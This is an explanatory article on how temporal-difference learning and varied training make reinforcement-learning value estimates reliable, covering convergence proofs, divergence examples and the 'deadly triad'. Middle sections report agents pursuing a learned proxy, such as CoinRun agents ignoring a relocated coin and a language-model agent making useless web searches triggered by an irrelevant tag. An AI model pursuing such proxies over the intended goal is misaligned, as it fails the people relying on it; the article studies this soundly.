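# How prediction errors and varied training make value estimates reliable in reinforcement learning

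## What a value estimate is and how accidents can mislead it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the designer decides beforehand what earns it, such as winning a game or getting a robot out of a maze. Because reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, many agents use value estimates to choose what to do. These are running predictions of how much reward will follow from each situation or action. The agent learns them from experience, which can mislead it by accident. A poor move sometimes wins, and something that does nothing to produce reward may happen to be present whenever reward arrives. How reliable the predictions are depends on whether training removes the effects of such accidents.

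### The parts of a simple game

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to illustrate the basic terms. The agent plays crosses against an opponent who sometimes makes mistakes. The *state* is everything about the agent's situation that matters for what happens next, which here is the marks on the board when the agent's turn comes. An *action* is placing a cross on an empty square. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and it can include chance, as in "take the centre if it is free, otherwise pick a square at random". The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss.

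The *return* is the total reward that follows a state in one run. A run here is one game, so the return is either 1 or 0. In longer tasks designers often count later rewards for less, by multiplying reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. In noughts and crosses, a quick win is worth no more than a slow one, so γ can stay at 1.

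Suppose that, late in a game, the agent can place a cross that threatens to complete a row. In 70% of games the opponent blocks the threat and the game ends in a draw, for a return of 0. In the other 30% the agent completes the row and wins, for a return of 1. The *true value* of the move is the average return that follows it under a given policy, environment and set of opponents, here 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30. Similarly, the true value of a state is the average return from that state onwards.

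The true value is an average over everything that could happen. The agent sees only single outcomes, each a 1 or a 0, so no game returns a value like 0.30. The agent's *value estimate*, V, is its current guess at that average.

### Correcting an estimate by its error

The standard way to improve the guess is to move it a little towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × error

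The error is the outcome minus the old estimate, and the step size α is a number between 0 and 1. For simplicity, we can treat the threatening move and the opponent's reply as one step with an immediate reward. If the estimate is already at its true value of 0.30 and the agent makes the move and wins, the error is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. With a step size of 0.1, this one lucky win raises the estimate to 0.37, which is too high.

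The next time the agent makes the move, it wins with probability 0.3, for an error of +0.63, and fails to win with probability 0.7, for an error of −0.37. The average error is 0.3 × 0.63 − 0.7 × 0.37 = −0.07, so the estimate tends to fall back, although another win would raise it to 0.433. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the estimate's excess over 0.3 shrinks by a tenth with every play, from 0.07 to about 0.024 after ten more plays and 0.009 after twenty.

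The same arithmetic holds for any starting point. If the true mean is μ and the estimate is V, the average error is μ − V and the average correction is α(μ − V). This correction is positive when the estimate is too low, negative when it is too high, and zero only when V = μ. When V = μ = 0.30, each play still produces an error of +0.70 or −0.30, but the more frequent small errors cancel the large ones on average (0.3 × 0.70 = 0.7 × 0.30). The agent doesn't need to know μ, because wins and failures already occur in their true proportions.

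The step size determines how much the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true mean. One choice is 1/n on the nth play, which makes the estimate the average of all outcomes so far. For this move, its typical distance from the true mean (the standard deviation) is then 0.458/√n, or about 0.046 after 100 plays and 0.005 after 10,000. On the hundredth play, a lucky win raises an estimate of 0.30 by only 0.007.

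With a constant step size α, the estimate keeps fluctuating because the latest outcome always carries the same weight. Each new estimate is 1 − α times the old one plus α times the latest outcome, so the variance settles at a value v that satisfies v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ², where σ² is the variance of a single outcome (0.21 here). This gives v = σ²α/(2 − α). For α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.105, the same as for a plain average of 19 plays. Reducing α to 0.01 lowers it to about 0.032 but makes learning much slower.

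Designers still have a good reason to use constant steps. The textbook section *Temporal Differences* explains that a constant step does not converge to the average when outcomes vary, but it can follow a process that changes. Such change is common in reinforcement learning. As the agent's play improves, its early outcomes come from a weaker player, but a plain average would always count them as much as recent ones. The section adds that a method cannot both guarantee convergence to the average and keep adapting in this way.

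### Learning before the game is over

Most games last longer than one exchange, which raises the question of what the agent should compare its estimate with. *Monte Carlo estimation* waits for the end of the run and uses the return actually observed, so that the error is G − V(s) for a state s. Temporal-difference (TD) learning waits only one step. It builds its target from the reward r just received and the estimate for the next state, s′:

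δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The quantity δ is the *TD error*, and the update is V(s) ← V(s) + αδ. Correcting one estimate towards another is called *bootstrapping*.

The method is justified because the return from s is the next reward plus γ times the return from s′. The true value of s is therefore the average of the next reward plus γ times the true value of s′. If the estimates for the next states are right, the average TD error is zero exactly when V(s) is also right, by the earlier argument for a single move. If they are wrong, V(s) moves towards a wrong target until they improve. Convergence theorems give conditions under which all the estimates eventually become correct.

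Suppose an earlier position in the noughts-and-crosses game has an estimate of 0.50, and play moves from there to a position with an estimate of 0.30. There is no reward yet, so δ = 0 + 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, and with a step size of 0.1 the earlier estimate drops to 0.48. If the agent then wins by luck, Monte Carlo estimation instead computes an error of 1 − 0.50 = +0.50 and raises the same estimate to 0.55. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a new position that leads to a familiar bad one, from which the player nevertheless wins. Sutton argues that the estimate for the bad position is a better standard for judging the new one than the win, because the luck that came afterwards doesn't affect it. This holds only if the estimate for the bad position is roughly right, and Sutton concedes that errors there are inevitable.

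If the estimates stay fixed during a run, the Monte Carlo error is the sum of the TD errors from that point on, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with travel times in place of rewards. A driver leaving the highway expects to be home in 15 minutes but gets stuck behind a slow truck and takes 23, so the Monte Carlo error is 8 minutes. The driver spends 10 minutes reaching a point where the estimate is another 10 (a TD error of 5), then 10 minutes reaching the home street, where the estimate is another 3 (an error of 3), and then 3 minutes as predicted (an error of 0). With a step size of one half, Monte Carlo estimation would add 4 minutes to the prediction for leaving the highway. The chapter calls this probably too large a change, since the truck was probably just bad luck.

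The idea goes back to a checkers program that Samuel described in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The program scored board positions with a weighted formula. After each move, it compared the score it had saved for the earlier position with a score obtained by looking ahead from the current one, and adjusted the weights using the difference, which Samuel called delta. Sutton calls this the earliest and best-known use of a TD method. Sutton's 1988 paper treated the method as a general way of learning to predict and supplied the first convergence proofs.

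### Two kinds of accident

A *lucky outcome* is a result better than the true value because of chance within a run. The win that lifted the estimate from 0.30 to 0.37 is an example. More games of the same kind correct the error, because chance helps the agent in some games and the opponent in others, and the average correction always moves the estimate toward the true mean. Samuel's checkers program used a crude form of this method. It played against itself as Alpha, which kept adjusting its scoring formula, and Beta, which kept its formula fixed during each game. At first, Beta adopted Alpha's formula after Alpha won a single game. Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games, because a single win could be due to chance.

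An agent can correct an estimate distorted by luck only if it keeps making the move. Overestimates tend to get corrected, because an agent that overrates a move will choose it again and get ordinary results. But if the first few tries of a good move go badly, the agent may stop making it, and the estimate will stay too low because no new outcomes update it. This is one reason designers make agents occasionally try actions that seem inferior.

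An *accidental correlation* is a feature that accompanies reward during training but does not produce it. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. The only reward was 10 for taking the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

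They also examined the *critic*, the part of the network that produces value estimates while another part chooses actions. They tested it on 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with the coin visible and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to predict reward from the place where the coin used to be.

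More runs of the same kind don't remove such a correlation, as a toy model shows. Let the estimate be the sum of two weights, one that counts when the coin is beside the player and one that counts when the end wall is. Suppose the wall is easier to detect and its weight starts at 6, while the coin's starts at 0. On the training levels the coin and wall always appear together, so the estimate beside them is 6, the reward is 10 and the error is 4. Because both weights count there, the update rule raises them equally, until they reach 8 and 2 and the error is zero. The gap between them stays at 6 however many of these levels the agent plays. If the coin is then moved away from the wall, the errors return. The estimate at the wall is 8 but there is no reward, so the update lowers only the wall's weight. When the agent reaches the coin, the estimate is 2 and the reward is 10, which raises only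 the coin's weight.

A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), indicates that the accident can still mislead an agent after long training. Its standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right, and got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline that chose randomly among actions that moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that this small gap may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

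The variety of layouts and obstacles in those levels did not help, because the coin's position relative to the end never varied. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result: after training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, the agent could handle coins placed anywhere. In both experiments, the training had to include levels where the coin was not at the end.

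An agent's own habits can also create accidental correlations. Suppose an agent enters the left-hand corridor of a maze only when it already holds the key to the exit. In its experience the corridor is correlated with reward, although the reward depends only on the key. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calls this problem policy confounding and finds that a common training signal, the advantage (how much better an action is than the state's average), weakens the effect by giving less weight to the choices that the current policy makes most often. The correlation can weaken without any change to the environment, as long as the agent's usual routes stop dominating the experience it learns from.

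Language-model agents can learn the same kind of accidental association. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. They attached an irrelevant tag to the factual questions only. When they later added the tag to school mathematics problems from a different test set, the rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. The reward depended only on the final answer, which the useless searches did little to harm, so training barely discouraged them. These measurements concern the policy, not a critic. They suggest that more training of the same kind can make the problem worse, since such shortcuts appeared only for the tool that the agent had learned to use well.

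### Accurate about what?

The CoinRun critic's estimates were in one sense correct during training, because on those levels being near the end wall did mean that reward was close. They became wrong when the environment changed, because a value always depends on the policy, the environment and any opponents. In the noughts and crosses example, the move is worth 0.30 against an opponent who misses the threat in 30% of games. The same move is worth 0 against an opponent who never misses it, and 0.50 against one who misses it half the time. If the agent itself overlooked the winning square in half of its chances, the original 0.30 would fall to 0.15.

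Bad play by opponents often misled Samuel's checkers program in this way. When a position looked better than its earlier score, it might have been good all along, or the opponent might have blundered. Samuel therefore made the program adjust less after such increases than after decreases. This protects a program that will later meet stronger players, but an exact estimate of its prospects against the opponent who blundered would have given increases and decreases full weight.

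A value also depends on the reward as the designer defined it, whether or not that reward captures what the designer wanted. With a badly chosen reward, an agent can score well and still do something nobody intended. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this problem from the one they study, in which the CoinRun reward was correct but the agents scored poorly on it once the coin had moved. Samuel's checkers program is an early example of the bad-reward problem. One term in its scoring formula counted the program's advantage in pieces, and the experimenter fixed the sign of that term as part of defining the task. With the sign reversed, the program played "give-away" checkers, in which each player tries to lose pieces, and learning could only make it better at losing them.

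## Mathematical proofs that the estimates converge, and their conditions

A TD update moves one estimate toward a target that contains another estimate. Early in training both are usually wrong, so convergence to the true values is not obvious. Between 1988 and 1994 researchers proved that the estimates do converge to those values if the agent can set the estimate for each state independently, keeps returning to every state and shrinks its step sizes at a suitable rate. The guarantees are weaker when many states share parameters, as in a neural network, and in some cases the estimates grow without limit.

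### The Bellman equation and the shrinking error

Let v(s) be the true value of state s under a fixed policy, and V(s) the agent's estimate of it. In symbols, the relation between successive true values that justifies TD learning is

v(s) = r̄(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) v(s′)

Here r̄(s) is the average reward on leaving s, P(s′|s) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the *Bellman equation*. Each state has one, and if γ is below 1, only the true values satisfy all of them.

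The equation assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. Sutton varies the example of the new position and the familiar bad one so that players who reach the bad position from the new one always win, which violates this assumption. A single estimate for the bad position averages over all the ways players reached it. TD learning passes that low average back to the new position, although a player there is certain to win.

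Suppose now that the agent knows all the probabilities and replaces every estimate by the right-hand side of its Bellman equation, using the current V in place of v. This operation is a *full backup*. Subtracting the true equation from the backup gives the new error:

new V(s) − v(s) = γ Σ P(s′|s) [V(s′) − v(s′)]

The new estimate and the true value include the same average reward, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves γ times a weighted average of the old errors. An average can't be larger than its largest member, so if no old error exceeds E, no new error exceeds γE. Mathematicians call an operation with this property a contraction.

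For example, suppose an agent moves back and forth between two states, A and B. It receives a reward of 0 on leaving A and 1 on leaving B, and γ is 0.9. The Bellman equations are v(A) = 0.9v(B) and v(B) = 1 + 0.9v(A), so the true values are about 4.74 and 5.26. If the agent starts with estimates of 100 for A and 0 for B, one full backup changes them to 0.9 × 0 = 0 for A and 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91 for B. The error of 95.26 at A becomes an error of 85.74 at B, which is a tenth smaller. The next backup moves the error back to A and shrinks it by another tenth. Each backup includes the real reward at full weight but multiplies the old estimates by 0.9, so the effect of the starting estimates shrinks toward zero.

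After k backups, at most γᵏ of the largest initial error remains. With γ = 0.9, 44 backups leave just under 1% of it (0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097), which in the example is an error of 0.92. With γ = 0.99, the same reduction takes 459 backups. In general, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025), the number of backups needed is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the initial error to the target error. For γ = 0.9 and a hundredfold reduction, this limit is about 46, slightly more than the exact count of 44.

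This argument fails when γ is 1, as it often is in games such as noughts and crosses, because γE then equals E. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) covers this case by requiring that every policy eventually reach an end state, whose value is known. A suitably weighted version of the largest error then shrinks with every backup.

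### Replacing full backups with samples

An agent usually doesn't know the probabilities that a full backup requires. Jaakkola and colleagues explain that it can instead use the next state that occurs. The environment produces each s′ with its true probability, so the sampled target r + γV(s′) equals the full backup on average. The step size α limits the effect of any single sample.

How α should shrink over time is a question that Robbins and Monro had already studied in 1951 for a broader class of averaging methods. The standard conditions are

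Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

so the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The sum of the steps determines whether the agent can get away from its initial guess. Suppose the steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to a finite number. Even with a perfectly steady target, the fraction of the initial error that remains is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which never falls below one half. The sum of the squares determines whether the noise dies out, because a step of size α adds noise with a variance proportional to α². Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions, since their sum grows without limit and their squares add up to about 1.64. A constant step meets only the first, which is why the estimate for the threatening move in noughts and crosses never settled.

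The conditions apply to each state separately and include only the step sizes used to update that state's estimate. If the agent stops visiting a state after a hundred tries, the step sizes for that state have a finite sum and its estimate may stay wrong. The first condition therefore already requires the agent to visit every state infinitely often.

The targets also change while the agent is averaging, so the proof needs the contraction again. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and no estimate is off by more than 10. The sampled targets are then off by at most 9 on average. With enough visits to every state, the noise averages out and all estimates come to within a little more than 9 of the truth. The targets are then off by at most a little more than 8.1 on average, and with more visits the estimates become about as accurate. Jaakkola and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general theorem, which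 requires that the average error of the targets be at most γ times the largest current error and that the variance of the targets grow no faster than the square of that error.

### The convergence theorems

Sutton's 1988 convergence proof covers TD(0), the one-step method described so far, in tasks where every run eventually ends. The method estimates each state's value as a weighted sum of that state's list of numerical features. These feature lists must be linearly independent, meaning that no state's list is a weighted sum of other states' lists. The agent can then set each state's estimate independently, as if it kept a table. Under these conditions, and with a small enough constant step size, the *expected* estimates converge to the true values.

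Convergence of the expected value is a weak form of convergence. Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *TD(λ) Converges with Probability 1*, point out that a series of independent random numbers with the same mean also satisfies it, although the numbers never settle. The stronger form, convergence with probability one, means the estimates settle at the true values in essentially every training run. Runs in which they don't settle are possible but have probability zero, like a fair coin landing heads forever.

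In 1992 Dayan extended Sutton's theorem to TD(λ), a family of methods that lies between pure bootstrapping and Monte Carlo estimation. Instead of one step, an agent can wait n steps, add up the discounted rewards and only then use an estimate:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

The n-step target multiplies the error of its final estimate by γⁿ. With γ = 0.9 and five steps, at most 59% of that error remains on average. However, using more steps also adds more randomness. TD(λ) averages the targets for all n and gives the n-step target a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Setting λ = 0 leaves only the one-step target, and λ = 1 gives the observed return.

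The first proof with probability one concerned a different method, *Q-learning*, which Watkins had introduced in 1989. It learns the value of taking each action a in each state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over all actions b available in the next state. The agent can therefore learn the value of the best policy while following another one that explores more. (Taking the maximum of noisy estimates also tends to make them too high during training.) The full backup for Q-learning is a contraction as well, because the maxima of two lists of numbers never differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries.

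Watkins and Dayan (*Q-Learning*, 1992) proved that Q-learning's value estimates converge with probability one if rewards are bounded, the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. They note that no method could guarantee finding the best policy if the agent tried some actions only finitely often. An agent that abandons a good move after a few unlucky games therefore doesn't meet the conditions of the proof.

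Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the step size. The bottom card holds the initial estimates. To take action a in state s, a player searches the deck from the top for a card with that state and action, then tosses a biased coin whose chance of heads equals the step size on the card. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state on the card and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. Watkins and Dayan show that the current Q-values equal the best values achievable in this game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transitions approach those of the real environment. The chance of reaching the bottom card within any fixed number of moves approaches zero, so the initial estimates lose their influence.

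If each state has only one action, Q-learning becomes TD(0), so the theorem covers that method too. Dayan and Sejnowski then proved convergence with probability one for a slightly modified version of TD(λ) that keeps the estimates inside a large fixed range. Jaakkola and colleagues obtained both results from their general theorem, without that restriction.

How the agent explores matters more for methods that learn about the policy they are following, which Singh et al. call on-policy. They call Q-learning off-policy because it can update its estimates using actions the agent did not take. If an on-policy method also improves its policy, a proof that it converges has to specify the exploration in more detail, because the actions taken directly affect the updates.

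All of these theorems describe what happens as training continues forever. Dayan and Sejnowski also derived how fast the error shrinks. If the step size shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of runs, then under an additional condition the error shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. They warn that this can be too slow for real problems, especially those with many states.

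### Many states that share parameters

A table is impossible for a game like chess, where the agent will never see most positions even once. Designers instead compute the estimate from features of the state. The simplest version is linear, V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …, where the x's are features such as the number of pieces and the w's are adjustable weights. After each step, TD(0) changes every weight by α times the TD error times that weight's feature. One correction affects every state with the same features. This lets the agent evaluate new positions, but correcting one estimate can make another less accurate.

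Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD(λ) still converges with probability one when the agent follows a fixed policy and updates its weights as it goes. The true values may lie out of reach, because no choice of weights may produce them. The theorem therefore compares the final error with that of the best possible weights. The shorter version of the paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, gives the bound as

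final error ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × best achievable error

With γ = 0.9, the factor is 1/0.1 = 10 for λ = 0, 5.5 for λ = 0.5, and 1 for λ = 1. If the best weights give an error of 0.02, TD(0) might end with an error of up to 0.20, while TD(1) would end at 0.02. If some weights give exactly the true values, the best achievable error is zero, so TD learning finds those values for any λ.

The factor of 10 is larger than it needs to be. In a footnote, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy credit V. Papavassiliou with a tighter factor, (1 − λγ)/√((1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ)). For γ = 0.9 and λ = 0 this is about 2.3, so the error in the example could be at most 0.046. Bootstrapping still weakens the guarantee, though in practice a λ below 1 often speeds up learning.

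The error in these bounds is the square root of the average squared error, with each state weighted by how often the agent visits it. This weighting is also why the theorem requires the agent to sample states as often as its policy visits them. Linear TD(0) behaves on average as if it repeated two operations. A full backup produces new target values, and a least-squares fit then finds the weights that come closest to them, since the weights usually can't match them exactly. The fit never increases the distance between two sets of values if the distance uses the same weighting as the fit.

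The backup shrinks the distance when each state is weighted by its long-run frequency under the policy. If the agent picks a state with these frequencies and takes one step, the next state has the same frequencies. The average squared error is therefore the same over next states as over present states, and multiplying the errors by γ makes it smaller. With other weightings, the next step may lead mostly to states that had little weight in the fit. Their errors can be large, and the backup copies them to states with a lot of weight.

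Tsitsiklis and Van Roy state that for any sampling frequencies other than the policy's long-run visit frequencies, there is an environment and a set of features for which TD(0) diverges. Since the long-run frequencies are usually unknown in advance, the practical way to match them is to update states in the order in which the policy visits them.

### How the estimates can diverge

A two-state example from the lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* shows this failure. Both estimates depend on a single weight w, with the first state's estimate equal to w and the second's equal to 2w. The first state always leads to the second, with no reward. Suppose w starts at 10, γ is close to 1 and the step size is 0.1. When the agent moves from the first state, estimated at 10, to the second, estimated at 20, the TD error is about 10 and w rises to 11. But this also raises the second estimate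 to 22. The next time the agent makes this move, the error is about 11 and w rises to 12.1.

In general, the TD error is γ × 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w, and each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1). When γ is above 0.5, this multiplier is greater than 1, so w grows without limit, and a smaller step size α only slows the growth.

The example depends on the agent never updating the second state. Suppose the agent does update it, and the run ends after that state, again with no reward, so both true values are zero. The TD error on the last step is 0 − 2w. Because the second state's estimate is 2w, the update changes w by −4αw. One pass through both states then takes w from 10 to 11 and down to 6.6, and repeated passes bring it to zero. With a very small step size α, w still grows if the last step appears in the data less than once for every four times the first step appears.

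Such gaps arise in off-policy learning, where the agent estimates the value of one policy while another policy chooses the actions. If the agent reaches the second state and takes an action that the policy being evaluated would never take, that step carries no information about that policy, and a standard correction gives it a weight of zero. The high estimate for the second state has already raised the estimate for the first, and nothing lowers either estimate.

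In 1995 Baird published a complete environment in which this happens. The version in *Off-policy methods with approximation* has seven states, eight weights and no rewards, so every true value is zero. Setting all the weights to zero gives exactly the right estimates. The estimate is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states, where wᵢ is that state's own weight, and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. The policy to be evaluated always moves to the seventh state. The policy that collects the data moves there only one time in seven and otherwise moves to one of the other six at random, so it visits all seven states equally often.

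The weights start at 1, except for w₇, which starts at 10. The first six estimates are therefore 3 and the seventh is 12. With γ = 0.99, the target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The TD error is 8.88 at each of the first six states and −0.12 at the seventh. If the agent averages the updates over all seven states with a step size of 0.01, the six positive errors raise the shared weight w₈ by about 0.076. This weight counts twice in the seventh estimate, which rises by 0.151, while the other six rise by 0.127. The errors at the first six states therefore grow from 8.88 to 8.90, and with further updates the weights grow without limit.

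This calculation uses exact averages, so the failure is not due to sampling error, and more data from the same policy would not help. The estimates do converge if each state is updated as often as the policy under evaluation visits it, and that policy spends its time in the seventh state. The problem is similar to an accidental correlation, which also goes away only when the mix of training data changes.

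*Off-policy methods with approximation* calls the combination of shared parameters, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". The estimates can diverge when all three are present, but any two are safe in the simple settings that the theory covers. Raising one estimate doesn't change the others if they are stored in a table instead of sharing parameters. The targets don't rise with the weights if they are observed returns instead of bootstrapped estimates. If the data come from the policy being evaluated, the agent also updates the states that its high estimates depend on.

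Divergence is possible but not the rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning And The Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) note that several algorithms combine all three elements successfully, so the theory is at least partly incomplete. They studied deep Q-networks, neural networks trained by Q-learning on stored past experience.

The linear theorem also does not cover neural networks, even when the data are on-policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a three-state example without rewards in which the estimates depend nonlinearly on one parameter. As the parameter grows, the three estimates trace a spiral away from the true values, which are all zero. A full backup brings the estimates closer to zero but also rotates them, so the point on the spiral nearest to the result lies further out than the point before the backup. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call the example somewhat contrived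 and leave open whether ordinary neural networks can fail in this way.

### Rates, step sizes and neural networks

Recent work has concentrated on how large the error can be after a finite number of steps. In one of the two kinds of result for linear TD(0), the error shrinks roughly like 1/T after T steps, but with a constant that can be very large. The constant depends on the inverse square of the curvature, which is a million when the curvature is 0.001. The curvature is small when some combination of features is close to zero in almost all the states that the agent visits. In CoinRun, for example, if the coin is away from the wall in only a few levels, the difference between the coin and wall features is nearly always zero, and the data contain little information about how to divide the credit between them.

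The other kind of result gives an error bound that shrinks more slowly, like 1/√T over T steps, but doesn't depend on the curvature. Earlier proofs of this kind required pulling the weights back whenever they left a fixed region, which practitioners don't do. *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Orabona, 2025) removed this requirement, which had been an open problem since 2018. Its step size shrinks slightly faster than 1/√t, because it is also divided by logarithms of the current step t and of T. This keeps the weights within a bounded distance of the solution on average, even though consecutive states are correlated.

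The error measure is the squared distance to the solution that linear TD(0) would eventually reach, so it excludes any error that the features make unavoidable. Reducing this squared distance tenfold takes about a hundred times as many steps. The guarantee applies to a weighted average of the weights over the whole run, not to the final weights.

The constants are far from practical. The proof requires dividing the step size by a number above 40, which Lee and Orabona describe as a conservative condition and not as advice for tuning. The theorem also requires log T to be at least 2/log³(1/a), where a is the factor by which the influence of the starting state fades with each step. For a = 0.5, T must be at least about 400 steps. For a = 0.9, T must be more than 10⁷⁴⁰ steps, although the influence of the starting state still fades within a few dozen.

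Most convergence results for neural networks hold only under restrictive conditions. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 result by Xu and Gu for a fixed policy. In that result, one part of the error shrinks as the number of updates grows. Another part shrinks as the network's width, m, grows, in proportion to m^(−1/6), so halving it requires a network 64 times as wide. The paper also cites a 2023 result with much faster convergence, which assumes that the network can represent the true values and starts close enough to them.

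Li and colleagues ask how a network forms useful features while its targets are still wrong. In practice, a network takes only a few small steps before its targets change, but earlier analyses often assumed that it nearly solves each prediction problem first. Li and colleagues analyze a critic with one hidden layer in an artificial family of tasks. Each run has H stages, and rewards and transitions depend on quadratic functions of a d-dimensional observation. The agent has to learn these functions from data it collects by acting at random. After every batch of runs, each network takes a single gradient step and the targets are recomputed.

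The first informative update already changes the hidden layer so that its features correlate with the relevant quadratic function. The paper compares this full update with one that changes only the output layer. The full update predicts strictly better, and its average response to the quadratic signal is 2(d + 1) times as large for a d-dimensional observation, or 22 times as large when d = 10.

The signal then moves backwards through the run. The last stage can learn from real rewards at the first update, and each earlier stage can start one update after the stage that follows it. A stage with no reward of its own learns entirely from the estimates for the following stage. Even if those estimates are much too small, they can vary with the observation in the right way, which is enough for the earlier stage to learn which features matter. Both stages continue to improve together. The error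 from incomplete training shrinks exponentially in K/(Hd), where K is the number of updates, so the updates required grow in proportion to the number of stages H and the dimension d. The remaining error comes from limited data and limited width, and possibly from a shift that is the same for all actions and so doesn't affect which one looks best.

This setting contains all three elements of the deadly triad, since the agent bootstraps with a neural network and learns about the best actions by taking random ones. However, each stage has its own network, so correcting the estimate for one stage doesn't change the next stage's estimate, which is used to compute the target. This rules out the feedback that drives w to infinity in the two-state example. Many practical systems use one network for all states, so the theorem doesn't cover them and the feedback can still occur.

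### Applying the theorems to trained agents

In the simplest case, where an agent keeps a table of estimates, follows a fixed policy and meets the conditions on step sizes and visits, the theorems guarantee that early luck doesn't affect the values its estimates converge to. Deployed systems rarely meet these conditions, most often because the policy keeps changing. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy state that their analysis doesn't apply when the agent uses its estimates to choose actions, unless the policy eventually settles, and there are examples in which it never does. The theorem for Q-learning allows the agent's behavior to change but assumes a fixed environment. An opponent that is also learning violates this assumption, because the same move then leads to different results at different times.

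Even when the linear theorem applies, it bounds only an average error over the states that the agent visits. Suppose that one position accounts for one in 10,000 of those visits, and the agent rates it as a certain win when it is a certain loss. That error of 1 adds only 1/10,000 to the average squared error, so if all other estimates were perfect, the root-mean-square error would be 0.01. But if an opponent can steer the game into that position, the agent's estimate there will be off by 1 every time.

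The proofs also assume a given training environment. Linear TD learning, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analyze it, has a unique solution only if the features are linearly independent. In the toy model of CoinRun, the features for the coin and the wall are identical in every training state. Training reached weights of 8 for the wall and 2 for the coin, but this is one of many correct solutions, and weights of 0 and 10 would fit equally well. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy remark that redundant features do not prevent convergence, since dropping the extra weight gives the same estimates. This holds in the training levels, but once the coin moves away from the wall, only weights of 0 for the wall and 10 for the coin give the right estimates.

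## Small problems where the true values are known

The convergence theorems describe training that goes on forever. After a limited number of games, TD learning and Monte Carlo estimation usually give different estimates, and the theorems don't show which are closer to the true values. Nobody knows the true values in a game like chess, so researchers have compared the two methods on problems small enough for exact calculation. On these problems, luck usually affects TD's estimates less, sometimes much less, but the advantage depends on how the states connect and can disappear.

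### A lucky win from a bad position

Sutton gives the example of a game player who reaches a new position that leads to a familiar bad one. Suppose the player has learned from long experience that the bad position leads to a win in only 10% of games, so its estimate is 0.10. The new position starts with an estimate of 0.50. The player moves from it to the bad position and then wins by luck. If the bad position always follows the new one, the true value of the new one is also 0.10.

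With a step size of 0.1, Monte Carlo estimation computes an error of 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 and raises the new position's estimate from 0.50 to 0.55. TD computes an error of 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 and lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.46 before the game ends. The win then raises the estimate for the bad position, but only slightly if the step size there has shrunk with experience. With a step size of 1/500, it rises from 0.10 to 0.1018.

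A loss is nine times as likely as a win and would lower the Monte Carlo estimate to 0.45, slightly closer to the truth than TD's 0.46. The average over wins and losses is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.46, so both methods approach the true value at the same average speed, but the Monte Carlo estimate varies more with luck. After 20 games from the new position, TD's estimate is about 0.15 if the bad position's estimate has stayed at 0.10. The Monte Carlo estimate also averages about 0.15, but with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

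The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives an everyday equivalent. A commuter moves to a new office building but still enters the highway at the same place on the drive home. Their predictions from the highway onward are already good, so only the first stretch is unfamiliar.

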